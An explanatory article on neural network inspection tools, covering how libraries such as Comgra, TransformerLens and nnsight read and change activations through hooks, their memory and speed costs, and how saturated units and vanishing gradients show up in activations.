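# Neural network inspection tools in debugging, architecture design and mechanistic interpretability

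## What do neural network inspection tools show?

Neural network inspection tools are programs that record, display or change the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Engineers use them to find faults in training and to decide how to build the next network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use them to reverse-engineer the computations that lead a trained network to its answers. A network's owner can print any number in it, but the numbers are hard to interpret because there are millions or billions of them and none is labeled.

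A neural network is a calculation that runs in stages, called layers. Each layer takes an array of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed for all inputs. Each layer's results are called activations, and the network computes them again for every input.

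### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes its activation by multiplying the input by its weight and replacing any negative result with zero. The first unit's weight is 0.5 and the second's is −1. The output is 3 times the first unit's activation plus 1 times the second's.

For the input 2, the first unit computes 0.5 × 2 = 1. The second computes −1 × 2 = −2, which becomes 0. The output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. This computation from input to output is called the forward pass.

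Suppose the right answer was 5. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. Here it is the squared error, (3 − 5)² = 4. The backward pass works from the loss towards the input and computes a gradient for each weight and activation. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight or activation changes. For the output, the gradient is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, so raising the output slightly would lower the loss. Multiplying backwards through the network gives gradients of −4 for the output weight of 3, −12 for the first unit's activation and −24 for the first unit's weight of 0.5.

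Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, gives the standard rule, which in words is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight of 3 becomes 3.04 and the weight of 0.5 becomes 0.74. The same input now gives an output of about 4.5, and the loss falls from 4 to 0.25. Real training repeats this update many thousands of times, usually averaging the gradients over a batch of examples. The loss curve is a plot of the loss against the number of steps.

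The second hidden unit's activation was 0, so the gradient on its outgoing weight was also 0. The gradient on its incoming weight was 0 because a slightly different weight would still have given a negative number, and hence an activation of 0. Neither weight changes, and if every training input is positive, neither ever will.

### Why the loss curve is a poor guide

If we delete that second unit and train again, the loss is exactly the same at every step. But for the input −2, the network with two units outputs 2 and the network with one unit outputs 0. The loss curve doesn't show this difference because it is computed only from positive inputs. Printing the activations would quickly show that the second unit is zero for all of these inputs.

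Large networks have the same problem in less clear-cut forms. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) point out in *iNNspector* that loss and accuracy compress a great deal of information into one figure, and developers often choose between models on those figures alone. Bengio describes how a large top layer can bring the training error to zero by fitting the examples individually, even though the layers below it extract poor features because training never optimised them properly. He advised plotting the mean, spread and histogram of activations and gradients for each layer throughout training.

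Direct comparisons also show that networks with similar losses differ internally. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights, and found that they shared a core set of features, while some rare features appeared in one network and not in another. In *Deep Ensembles* (2019), image classifiers with different random starts reached similar losses, but their predictions on individual images differed.

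Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a family of models that includes classifiers and language models. They proved that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then (under a mild condition) their internal representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. If the probabilities are only nearly equal, the representations can still be very different. To show this, they took a model in which each input's internal vector points towards the vector for its class, then built a second model that shuffles which classes are neighbours. As the class vectors grow longer, both models approach certainty about the same answers, so the difference between their outputs approaches zero, but their internal arrangements remain as different as before. The team also trained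 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and found pairs with similarly good performance but substantially different representations.

These results concern networks' final loss, not whole loss curves, and an internal difference between networks is not in itself a fault. Nielsen and colleagues also found, on synthetic data, that wider networks had more similar representations, so these differences may shrink as networks grow. The results support the modest conclusion that a good loss does not determine what the network computes internally.

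### The parts of a transformer

Much interpretability work concerns transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back.

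*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Researchers still use this description. For example, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) restates it as a formal proposition.

Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes attention weights over the current token and the earlier ones, mixes information from their streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feedforward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, applies a non-linear function to get neuron activations, multiplies those by a second matrix, and adds the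 result back to the stream.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%.

Because everything enters the stream by addition, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a sum over components:

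logits = (embedding + sum of head outputs + sum of MLP outputs) × unembedding

The formula, which leaves out the rescaling steps known as layer normalization, lets a researcher calculate how much each head or MLP adds directly to the score of a given token. The embedding has its own term, which no layer changes. Elhage and colleagues found that this term often carries simple statistics of word pairs, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". The sum covers only direct effects, so a head can have a small term and still be essential because a later head uses its output.

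The same algebra limits what anyone can learn from raw values. The residual stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues show that one could rotate it, and adjust the matrices around it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single number in the stream therefore need not mean anything. According to Ferrando and colleagues, individual neuron activations inside an MLP are more likely to be meaningful, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, which prevents the same free rotation.

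### What the tools let a user do

The simplest tools plot summary statistics as a network trains. TensorBoard, which began as a companion to the TensorFlow framework, plots losses, accuracies and weight distributions, and lets users compare runs.

Some tools draw the computation graph, a diagram with a node for each operation and arrows showing which operations feed into others. Netron draws it at the level of layers and accepts models from several frameworks. TorchLens draws it for models written in the PyTorch framework and also extracts their hidden activations.

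Comgra belongs to a group of tools for browsing recorded tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one layer's activations for a whole batch. During training, Comgra saves the tensors the user has named, and it displays them afterwards in a browser window.

The last group lets users intervene on a running model, commonly through hooks, which are user-written functions that the framework calls when a chosen part of the network runs. TransformerLens loads popular language models and lets users read and edit their activations. nnsight lets users inspect and manipulate the internals of deep learning models more generally. pyvene focuses on interventions in PyTorch models, which its developers present as a way to improve models as well as to understand them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) added *circuit-tracer* because the existing tools for finding and checking circuits, the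 sets of connected components behind a particular output, were complex and spread across several libraries.

The groups overlap (TensorBoard also draws graphs), but the difference between observing a network and intervening on it matters for every use of these tools. In the small network above, an ablation, which removes a component's contribution, shows that the output for this input depends entirely on the first unit. Setting that unit's activation to zero drops the output from 3 to 0 and raises the loss from 4 to 25. Setting the second unit's activation to zero changes nothing, since it was already zero. A user who only observed the network might well blame the second unit for the initial loss of 4, because it always outputs zero while the first unit looks normal.

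### Comgra and the problem of recording

Dietz, Fellenz and colleagues (2024) claim that Comgra is useful for debugging, architecture design and mechanistic interpretability, the widest range of uses claimed for a single tool. Comgra, short for "computation graph analysis", is an open-source library for PyTorch.

Neural network inspection tools are designed to deal with the fact that nobody can run training backwards. An engineer who wants to know, after three days of training, what the gradients in layer 4 looked like on the first morning has to restart training unless the program saved them. Saving everything is impractical. A modest transformer with 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, training on 32,000 tokens per step, produces about 295 million residual-stream values per step, which take up more than a gigabyte at four bytes each. Over 100,000 steps, that comes to more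 than 100 terabytes, before counting attention weights, neuron activations or gradients.

Comgra records selectively but broadly. The user adds calls to the training script that mark the start of each step, register tensors under chosen names and store the gradients after the backward pass. Recording can be frequent early in training and sparse later. The user can also sort training steps into types, such as steps with very long inputs. Comgra schedules recording separately for each type, so that rare kinds of input still appear in the logs.

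The interface has three parts. The selectors at the top let the user pick a trial (one of several runs or architectural variants), a training step, a type of step, and either a tensor or its gradient. Another selector switches between averages over the batch and a single example. If a node holds several tensors of the same kind, such as one for each token, a further selector switches between them.

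The dependency graph, below the selectors, shows only the tensors from the computation graph that the user chose to log. Colours distinguish inputs, parameters, intermediate values, targets and losses, and arrows appear only for the selected node. Omitting the other tensors makes the graph legible. It also means that two variants of an architecture may have the same dependency graph even if their full computation graphs differ, so the user can compare them node by node. The bottom of the screen shows the selected tensor's mean, mean absolute value, spread and largest absolute value, along with its individual values.

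This only partly solves the problem of deciding in advance what to record, because a tensor that the user never registered is still lost. In the version that Dietz and colleagues describe, the user also had to choose before each step whether to log it and under which type, so the program could not save a batch in response to strange results. They wrote that a fix was under way.

The paper lists use cases but reports no measured evaluation of the tool. It doesn't count the faults found, compare Comgra's users with engineers who used something else, or give figures to support its statement that recording causes no noticeable loss in performance. The closest thing to a result is in the documentation, on PyPI's *Comgra* page, which describes a bug that slowed a small network's learning without stopping it. Accuracy on sequences longer than those in training rose from 0.586 to 0.859 after the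 bug was fixed. These numbers come from the developers' own local trials, and they measure the bug's effect rather than how much Comgra helped to find it. Evidence for the three uses has to come from other work, and each use needs a different kind of evidence.

### Three uses and what would count as success

A debugging tool succeeds when it finds a real fault and repairing that fault removes the symptom. A strange-looking statistic is not enough, because in deep learning, as Spinner and colleagues note, there is often no definite connection between an error and its source. The cleanest test is to plant known faults in working programs and count how many the tool catches and how often it flags a healthy run.

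In architecture design, inspection tools are judged by whether they lead to a better network, meaning one that reaches a lower loss, trains more stably or needs less compute to run than its predecessor in a fair comparison. Such a comparison can show that the new design is better, but crediting the tool also requires evidence that somebody saw something in the activations and changed the design because of it.

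Mechanistic interpretability is the hardest of the three uses to evaluate because it produces explanations. Elhage and colleagues compare the work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. A programmer can check the recovered code by compiling it and seeing whether it behaves like the original. Researchers who claim to have found a mechanism in a network need a similar test. Their explanation should predict what the network will do when they ablate or replace the parts it covers, including on inputs they did not use to develop it.

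## How does the software read and change activations, and what does it cost?

PyTorch builds a network from modules, objects that each do one part of the calculation, such as a single layer or a whole attention block. A user can attach a hook to any module. Most interpretability libraries rely on these hooks, whatever their interface (Poupart, 2025, *TDHook*).

### Three hooks on a small network

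In PyTorch, the network with two hidden units from the previous section looks like this:

```python
import torch
from torch import nn

net = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(1, 2, bias=False),  # input to hidden units
                    nn.ReLU(),                    # negatives become zero
                    nn.Linear(2, 1, bias=False))  # hidden units to output
net[0].weight.data = torch.tensor([[0.5], [-1.0]])
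net[2].weight.data = torch.tensor([[3.0, 1.0]])
x = torch.tensor([[2.0]])
```

A forward hook on the ReLU module can save the hidden activations:

```python
saved = {}

def save(module, inputs, output):
    saved["hidden"] = output.detach().clone()

handle = net[1].register_forward_hook(save)
net(x)             # output: 3
handle.remove()
saved["hidden"]    # [1, 0]
```

Right after the ReLU module runs, PyTorch calls `save` with the module, its inputs and its output. The function stores a copy of the output (`clone`) without the records PyTorch keeps for the backward pass (`detach`). Because `save` returns nothing, the original output goes on to the last layer, and the result is still 3.

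If a forward hook does return a value, PyTorch uses that value in place of the module's output. An ablation therefore needs only a small change:

```python
def ablate(module, inputs, output):
    changed = output.clone()
    changed[:, 0] = 0
    return changed

handle = net[1].register_forward_hook(ablate)
net(x)             # output: 0
handle.remove()
```

The last layer now receives 0 and 0. For activation patching, the user would write in a value saved from another input instead of zero. If the user forgets to call `handle.remove()`, the first unit stays at zero in every later run, and PyTorch raises no error. *Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) lists having to keep track of active hooks as a drawback of the approach.

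Reading a gradient takes a backward hook, which PyTorch calls as it works back from the loss:

```python
def save_gradient(module, grad_input, grad_output):
    saved["gradient"] = grad_output[0].clone()

handle = net[1].register_full_backward_hook(save_gradient)
loss = (net(x) - 5).pow(2).sum()
loss.backward()
handle.remove()
saved["gradient"]  # [-12, -4]
```

The −12 is the gradient for the first unit's activation, matching the hand calculation. The −4 means that raising the second unit's activation would lower the loss. The other argument, `grad_input`, holds −12 and 0, because ReLU passes no gradient back through a negative input.

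The main limit of PyTorch's hooks is that they give access only to what enters and leaves a module, as Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. If the programmer had called `torch.relu` inside a larger module instead of making ReLU its own module, the three hooks above would have nowhere to attach. Hooks usually can't reach the attention pattern, the table of attention weights between positions, for the same reason.

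A hook also depends on the exact form of a module's output. In Hugging Face's transformers library, the main public collection of transformer code, Llama and Qwen layers used to return a tuple with the residual stream as the first item. From version 4.54, they returned the residual stream alone, so a hook that read `output[0]` got only the first sequence in the batch instead of the whole batch. In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

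### What the libraries add to hooks

Anyone who writes hooks by hand has to learn where each model's components are in its code. In Hugging Face's implementations, GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.model.layers`. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens avoided this problem by reimplementing every model as one general transformer with named hook points and converting the published weights to fit. A researcher could then use the same line of code to read the attention pattern of layer 5 in any supported model. The function `run_with_cache` returns the logits and an activation cache, a dictionary of the run's activations keyed by hook name.

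But someone had to map each new architecture into the shared code by hand. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), who maintains the library, calls this its biggest pain point. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families at its release, and requests for more kept accumulating.

TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, has a new loader, TransformerBridge, that runs the original Hugging Face model instead of a reimplementation. An adapter for each architecture identifies the model's attention blocks, MLPs and other components, and adds uniformly named hook points to them. Larson says the bridge supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Older code still runs through a compatibility layer, but according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the next major version will remove the reimplemented models. The bridge currently lacks some earlier loading options, including the one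 that spread a model over several GPUs, and Larson describes its support for state-space models such as Mamba as a rough proof of concept.

The library nnsight also runs the original model, but the user writes the whole experiment as a block of ordinary-looking Python. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains that the library records the block's operations on activations as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. In this graph, "getter" connections carry values from the model to the user's operations, and "setter" connections carry results back. When the block ends, nnsight merges the graph with the model's own computation and runs the two together. The merged graph can't contain a loop, so a user can't set layer 3 with a value computed from layer 10 of the same run. One example uses three lines of code, compared with six using plain hooks,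 to set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the". This reverses the meaning of the model's continuation, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

Because the intervention graph is data, nnsight can also send it to another computer. Adding `remote=True` sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models loaded and shares each one among many researchers. NDIF returns only the values the user marked with `.save()`. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on OPT models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The network connection added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster than their own computing node for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

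Deferred execution makes mistakes harder to trace, since the values don't exist yet when Python reads the line that uses them. Developers of the newer tool *vLLM-Lens* found the graph approach challenging to debug. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues partly address this with a check of array shapes and number types while the graph is being built. nnsight also keeps each model's own component names, so Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin layer on top that uses the same component names across more than 50 model variants. nnterp tests a model as it loads, for example by checking that attention weights sum to 1 and that interventions change the output. These tests caught the Hugging Face change on the day it appeared.

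In pyvene, the user writes a configuration, called an intervention schema, that lists which activations to change and how. The library then attaches the hooks. Poupart recommends pyvene for large sweeps of causal experiments. A configuration is easy to vary and share, but the experiment has to be one the schema can express, whereas nnsight accepts almost any PyTorch code.

Johnson's Penzai, written for the JAX framework, doesn't use hooks. It stores a model as a nested data structure whose parts correspond one-to-one to the steps of the forward pass. To read attention patterns, the user selects every softmax inside an attention block and inserts a new layer after each one, which produces an edited copy of the model. The original does not change, so no forgotten hook can affect later runs. A user can also replace an MLP with a linear approximation, which would be awkward with hooks. These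 edits work only on models rebuilt from Penzai's components. In 2024, such models included Gemma, Llama, Mistral 7B and Pythia.

Poupart's TDHook works with any PyTorch model and is designed for models with several inputs, outputs or separate sub-networks, which are common in reinforcement learning. Its interface for reading and setting activations is similar to nnsight's, and it stores everything in TensorDicts, named collections of tensors. It includes more than 25 ready-made methods. In Poupart's benchmark, it ran one of them, integrated gradients, up to twice as fast as the widely used library Captum when there were several targets, though Captum used little memory. Poupart advises people who study language models to consider TransformerLens for its specialised utilities.

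### How much memory activations take

The libraries differ in convenience, but activations take up the same space in all of them. Consider a transformer with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, which processes a sequence of 2,048 tokens and uses 2 bytes per number. Saving the residual stream once per layer takes

32 layers × 2,048 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 0.5 GiB

for that one sequence (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). Attention patterns are larger because each head has a number for every pair of positions. With 32 heads per layer, they take

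32 layers × 32 heads × 2,048 × 2,048 positions × 2 bytes = 8 GiB.

Nearly half of the numbers in the attention patterns are zero, since no token attends to later ones, but the usual square array stores them anyway. Doubling the length of the text doubles the memory needed for the residual stream and quadruples the memory needed for the attention patterns. At 32,768 tokens, the residual stream takes 8 GiB and the attention patterns take 2,048 GiB.

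Few questions need all of this. The same sequence takes far less space if the user decides beforehand what to keep:

| What the user keeps | Size for one sequence |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, every layer and token | 0.5 GiB |
| Residual stream, one layer | 16 MiB |
| Residual stream, every layer, last token only | 256 KiB |
| Four summary statistics for each layer and token, at 4 bytes each | 1 MiB |
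| Four summary statistics for each layer | 512 bytes |
| Every attention pattern | 8 GiB |
| Each head's attention to the first token only | 4 MiB |

During training, recording one step in a hundred divides the total by another hundred. However, summaries lose information. A layer's mean can look normal even when one of its values is enormous. The layer's maximum would reveal that value, but not which token it belongs to. Patching needs the original values, so it can't be done from summaries.

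GPUs have limited memory, so tools usually move saved activations to the main computer over a much slower link. Even at 50 gigabytes a second, moving the 8 GiB of attention patterns takes about 0.17 seconds. Computing summary statistics on the GPU first leaves almost nothing to move.

Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib, their tool for recording activations during inference, by deliberately overloading the link. With a small set of hooks, the overhead was between 12.9% and 31.6%. With all 325 hooks, including attention patterns, it rose to between 575% and 726%, while ordinary PyTorch hooks reached 807%. DMI-Lib can also leave some users' requests out of the recording when the link is full, which cut the overhead in one overloaded run from 692% to 55.8%. The model still answered those requests, but their activations were lost.

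### Measured slowdowns

The choice of library hardly affects the speed of a single patching experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patched activations for a batch of 32 sentences on a machine with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. With Llama-3.1-8B, nnsight, pyvene, TransformerLens and a smaller library called baukit all took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. With GPT2-XL, TransformerLens was slower, taking 0.21 seconds while the others took 0.07. It also took about 21 seconds to load Llama, while the others took 4.5 to 6, probably because it had to convert the weights. These timings predate TransformerBridge.

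The differences are larger when a model generates long texts and the comparison is with optimised code. Yu and colleagues ran 500 requests through Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on an H100, with seven hooks in every layer. PyTorch hooks added an overhead of 34.0–59.8%, nnsight 54.1–71.2% and DMI-Lib 0.4–6.8%.

Much of this overhead comes from interrupting the GPU. Fast inference code records a sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and then replays it for each new token with little involvement from Python. An ordinary hook is a Python function, so the system has to abandon the replay to call it. DMI-Lib instead adds a copying step to the recorded graph, which writes the activation to a reserved area of GPU memory. A separate thread then moves it to the main computer while the model keeps running. When Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib without this mechanism on Qwen3-1.7B,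 the overhead for generating a token rose from 5% to 64%. Slower computation accounted for almost all of that overhead, and moving the data accounted for about a twentieth.

Large open models usually run on a dedicated inference engine such as vLLM, which keeps the GPU busy by processing tokens from many requests in one forward pass. An inspection tool for such an engine has to work out which rows of each activation belong to which request. The vLLM-Lens plugin reads the engine's record of where each request begins and ends, then saves or changes only the rows for the chosen request. It can therefore apply different interventions to two requests in the same pass.

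vLLM-Lens's developers generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B and saved one layer's residual stream for every token. Their plugin was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. It was 8.1 times as fast as hooks on the Hugging Face model, 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM edition of nnsight 0.6.3 and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. Most of the lead over the Hugging Face model comes from vLLM itself, which the developers say is roughly ten times as fast as the Hugging Face code. They also ran the comparison on the cluster they had tuned the plugin for. In a provisional test, a forthcoming version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four.

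vLLM-Lens works with very large models. On four machines with four H100s each, it took under four and a half minutes to apply three lie-detection probes (small classifiers that read activations) to 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters. The company Goodfire modified an inference engine for a similar purpose and reports collecting 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking in one night.

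Faster tools tend to offer a narrower choice of what to read. vLLM-Lens gives access only to the residual stream. vLLM has added its own way to extract hidden states, mainly to supply training data for the small draft models that speed up generation. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, written by DMI-Lib's developers, vLLM's documented method saves these states only for the prompt, so researchers need another tool to study how a model reasons while it writes. The vLLM Hook plugin can read and change attention as well as activations, but Yu and colleagues found it slow when extracting every layer's hidden states. At one request per second, the first token took 152–252 milliseconds, compared with 12–34 without the plugin.

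Every slowdown cited here was reported by the developers of one of the competing tools, and their baselines differ. For example, Yu and colleagues compared nnsight with optimised Hugging Face code, whereas Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with other research libraries. The figures are therefore more useful for understanding what makes the tools slow than for ranking them.

### Differences between the inspected model and the model in use

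An inspection tool may run a slightly different model from the one that people use, most obviously because the tool reimplements it. Larson calls any divergence between TransformerLens and the Hugging Face code a "latent source of bugs", and some of these bugs have occurred. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9.0 brought several models closer to their Hugging Face behaviour and fixed strange outputs from the Bloom models. Version 2.2.0 "greatly improves model accuracy across the board", according to an earlier changelog entry reproduced by Safety CLI. A researcher who used an older version may have studied a faulty copy. Larson and Dumas both raise the problem, but neither gives a measured difference, so it's hard to judge how much it matters. TransformerBridge avoids this source of error by running the original code, and its test suite compares each adapter's outputs with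 those of the original model.

TransformerLens also used to deliberately change a model's weights when loading it, which altered internal activations but not the predictions. One change involved layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before it enters a component. The model multiplies each rescaled number by a learned gain, and the next layer multiplies the result by a weight. If the rescaled number is 0.5, the gain is 3 and the weight is 2, the contribution is 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3. TransformerLens "folded" the gain into the weight, making the weight 6, so the contribution was still 3. But a hook placed after the normalization then read 0.5 instead of the original model's 1.5.

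The library also centred the weights that write to the residual stream by subtracting an average from them. This doesn't change the predictions of a model whose layer normalization removes the average anyway. It centred the unembedding too, which shifts all the logits by an equal amount. Logits of 2 and 0 become 1 and −1, and the probabilities remain 88% and 12%. These changes make it easier to calculate how much each component contributes to an answer. However, two researchers may report different sizes for the same activation because only one of them used processed weights. TransformerBridge leaves the weights as they are unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, so an old script can produce different activations in version 3 even though nothing is wrong. The TransformerLens migration guide lists this as the biggest change in behaviour.

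Recording an activation can change the model's output. Large models often store numbers in bfloat16, a 2-byte format so coarse that 1.003 becomes 1. Compilers speed up a model by fusing several operations into one, which can keep its intermediate results in a more precise 4-byte format. A hook between two of those operations forces the system to write the value to memory in bfloat16, so the next operation receives a rounded number. Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM. Hooks on the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights, changed the output slightly, while hooks on the residual stream, the MLP and most of the attention calculation left it bit-for-bit identical. When the model used 4-byte numbers throughout, none of the hooks they could attach changed the output.

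Fast attention code such as FlashAttention processes the sequence in blocks and never stores the full table of attention weights, so a hook cannot read it. To see the table, a researcher has to switch the model to the slower "eager" version of attention, as Yu and colleagues did to display two of Qwen3-0.6B's heads. nnterp requires the same switch. The two versions use the same formula but may round differently, so the displayed pattern may differ slightly from what the fast version computes.

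Compiled code can also skip a hook. When a system replays a CUDA graph, it repeats the recorded GPU operations without running the Python code around them. A Python hook added after the recording therefore has no effect, and a user trying to ablate a component might conclude from the unchanged output that the component doesn't matter. DMI-Lib installs its hooks before the recording for this reason. With any tool, users can test whether a hook works by making a drastic change, such as setting a whole layer's output to zero, and checking that the model's answer changes.

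None of these tools can inspect a model whose weights are secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF and nnsight give no access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but argue that companies could offer a similar service without releasing their weights. Anthropic inspects its models with an internal system called Garçon, but outside researchers have to study open models and hope that the findings apply to proprietary ones. Even among open models, researchers long favoured weaker ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%.

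## Which training faults can be seen in activations and gradients?

Several training faults produce recognisable patterns in activations or gradients. Most of these patterns also appear in healthy networks, so an engineer who sees one needs to know what else could have caused it.

### Saturated units

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. A unit is saturated when its input falls on one of the flat ends. A small change to its weights then barely affects its output, so its gradient is close to zero and it learns very slowly.

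Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, found this fault by plotting activations layer by layer. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units on four image datasets, including Shapeset-3×2, where the task was to name the one or two shapes in a small synthetic picture. At different times during training, they ran the same 300 test images through the network and computed the mean, spread and histogram of each layer's activations.

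In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the top hidden layer's activations quickly fell to almost 0, while the lower layers' average activations stayed above 0.5. The top layer began to recover only around epoch 100, and in a network with five hidden layers it never recovered.

Their proposed explanation is that the top layer's activations are little help in predicting the right answer at first, because the lower layers are still random. The output layer can reduce the loss faster by relying on its biases, which are learned constants that don't depend on the input, so training pushes the unhelpful activations towards 0. A sigmoid's curve is flat where its output is near 0, so little gradient gets through to improve the lower layers. Tanh has a similar shape but runs from −1 to 1 and is steepest at 0, so pushing its activations towards 0 doesn't block the gradient.

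An average activation near 0 is a warning sign in a sigmoid layer, where 0 is the saturated low end of the range, but not in a tanh layer, where 0 is the middle. A tanh layer can still be badly saturated with an average of 0 if half its activations are near −1 and half are near 1. This shows up in a histogram but not in the average. Glorot and Bengio saw tanh layers saturate one after another, starting with the one nearest the input, and could not explain why.

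Some saturation is harmless, since a unit that has learned to detect something clearly should output values near 0 or 1. Saturation is more likely to be a fault when a whole layer saturates early in training, its output is nearly the same for every input, and the loss stops falling. Glorot and Bengio advised against using sigmoids in hidden layers when the initial weights are small and random.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

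Gradients can also vanish when no unit is saturated. Consider a chain with one sigmoid unit per layer, where σ is the sigmoid function:

s = weight × previous activation + bias

activation = σ(s)

The chain rule gives the gradient one layer further back:

gradient for previous activation = weight × σ′(s) × gradient for this activation

Fleuret's *Parameter initialization* gives the same rule for whole layers, with a matrix in place of the single weight. The sigmoid's slope, σ′(s) = σ(s) × (1 − σ(s)), has a maximum of 0.25, reached when the activation is 0.5. With weights of size 1, each layer therefore shrinks the gradient to a quarter or less, and ten layers shrink it to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. If the units are saturated at 0.99, the slope is 0.0099 and ten layers leave about 10⁻²⁰ of the gradient.

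Vanishing gradients usually shrink from layer to layer on the way back to the input, but this may be visible only in the gradients for activations, not in those for weights. Suppose that each of five layers halves the activations in the forward pass and halves the gradients in the backward pass. The gradient for a weight is the activation below it times the gradient above it. That product is 1/16 × 1 in the top layer, 1/4 × 1/4 in the middle layer and 1 × 1/16 in the bottom layer. All three equal 1/16, so a plot of the weight gradients looks even. Glorot and Bengio were surprised to find this pattern in real networks at the start of training, and then explained it algebraically.

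They then calculated how large the initial weights should be to prevent the shrinking. Suppose a layer has n_in inputs and n_out outputs, its weights are random with an average of zero, and its units are still in the nearly straight part of their curve. Then

variance of outputs = n_in × variance of weights × variance of inputs.

The activations keep their size if n_in × variance of weights = 1. For the backward pass, the same reasoning requires n_out × variance of weights = 1. Both conditions hold only when n_in and n_out are equal, so Glorot and Bengio chose a compromise:

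variance of weights = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

To get this variance, they drew each weight at random from the range

−√6 / √(n_in + n_out) to +√6 / √(n_in + n_out).

The common rule at the time drew initial weights from the range ±1/√n_in, which makes n_in × the variance of the weights only 1/3. If each layer multiplies the variance of the activations by this factor, five equally wide layers reduce it to 1/243 of its starting value. For layers of 1,000 units, the new rule widens the range from ±0.032 to ±0.055.

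The table gives Glorot and Bengio's test errors, in per cent, for networks with five hidden layers. Softsign is a function similar to tanh, but it flattens more gradually.

| Function and initialisation | Shapeset | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, old | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh, old | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.9 | 70.58 |
| Tanh, new | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |
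| Softsign, old | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 | 69.14 |
| Softsign, new | 16.06 | 1.72 | 53.8 | 68.13 |

The new initialisation greatly improved tanh networks on Shapeset. The other gains were three percentage points or less, and softsign did slightly worse on MNIST. The derivation describes only the start of training, since the weights soon stop being independent of the activations. ReLU layers need about twice the weight variance, because ReLU sets roughly half of the values to zero.

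A summary of the whole network can hide vanishing gradients. *Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) presents a PyTorch tool that plots gradient statistics during training, and uses it to compare two versions of a small image classifier, one with ReLU units and one with sigmoids. The ReLU version trained considerably better, but histograms of all the gradients in each network looked similar. Histograms for each layer showed that several of the sigmoid network's layers had gradients of practically zero. The combined histogram hid them because the layers near the output contain most of the weights, and one layer holds about two-thirds of the 895,210 parameters.

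Small gradients don't always need fixing. In one run, the loss, the overall size of the gradient and the distance from the initial weights barely changed for about 100 steps. This looked like a bad initialisation, but the curvature of the loss (how quickly the gradient itself changes) was falling, and training then sped up without intervention. When gradients do vanish, an engineer can change the initialisation or use ReLU, which has a slope of 1 for positive inputs. Residual connections also help by adding a layer's input to its output. This makes the slope 1 plus the layer's own slope, so part of the gradient passes through unchanged.

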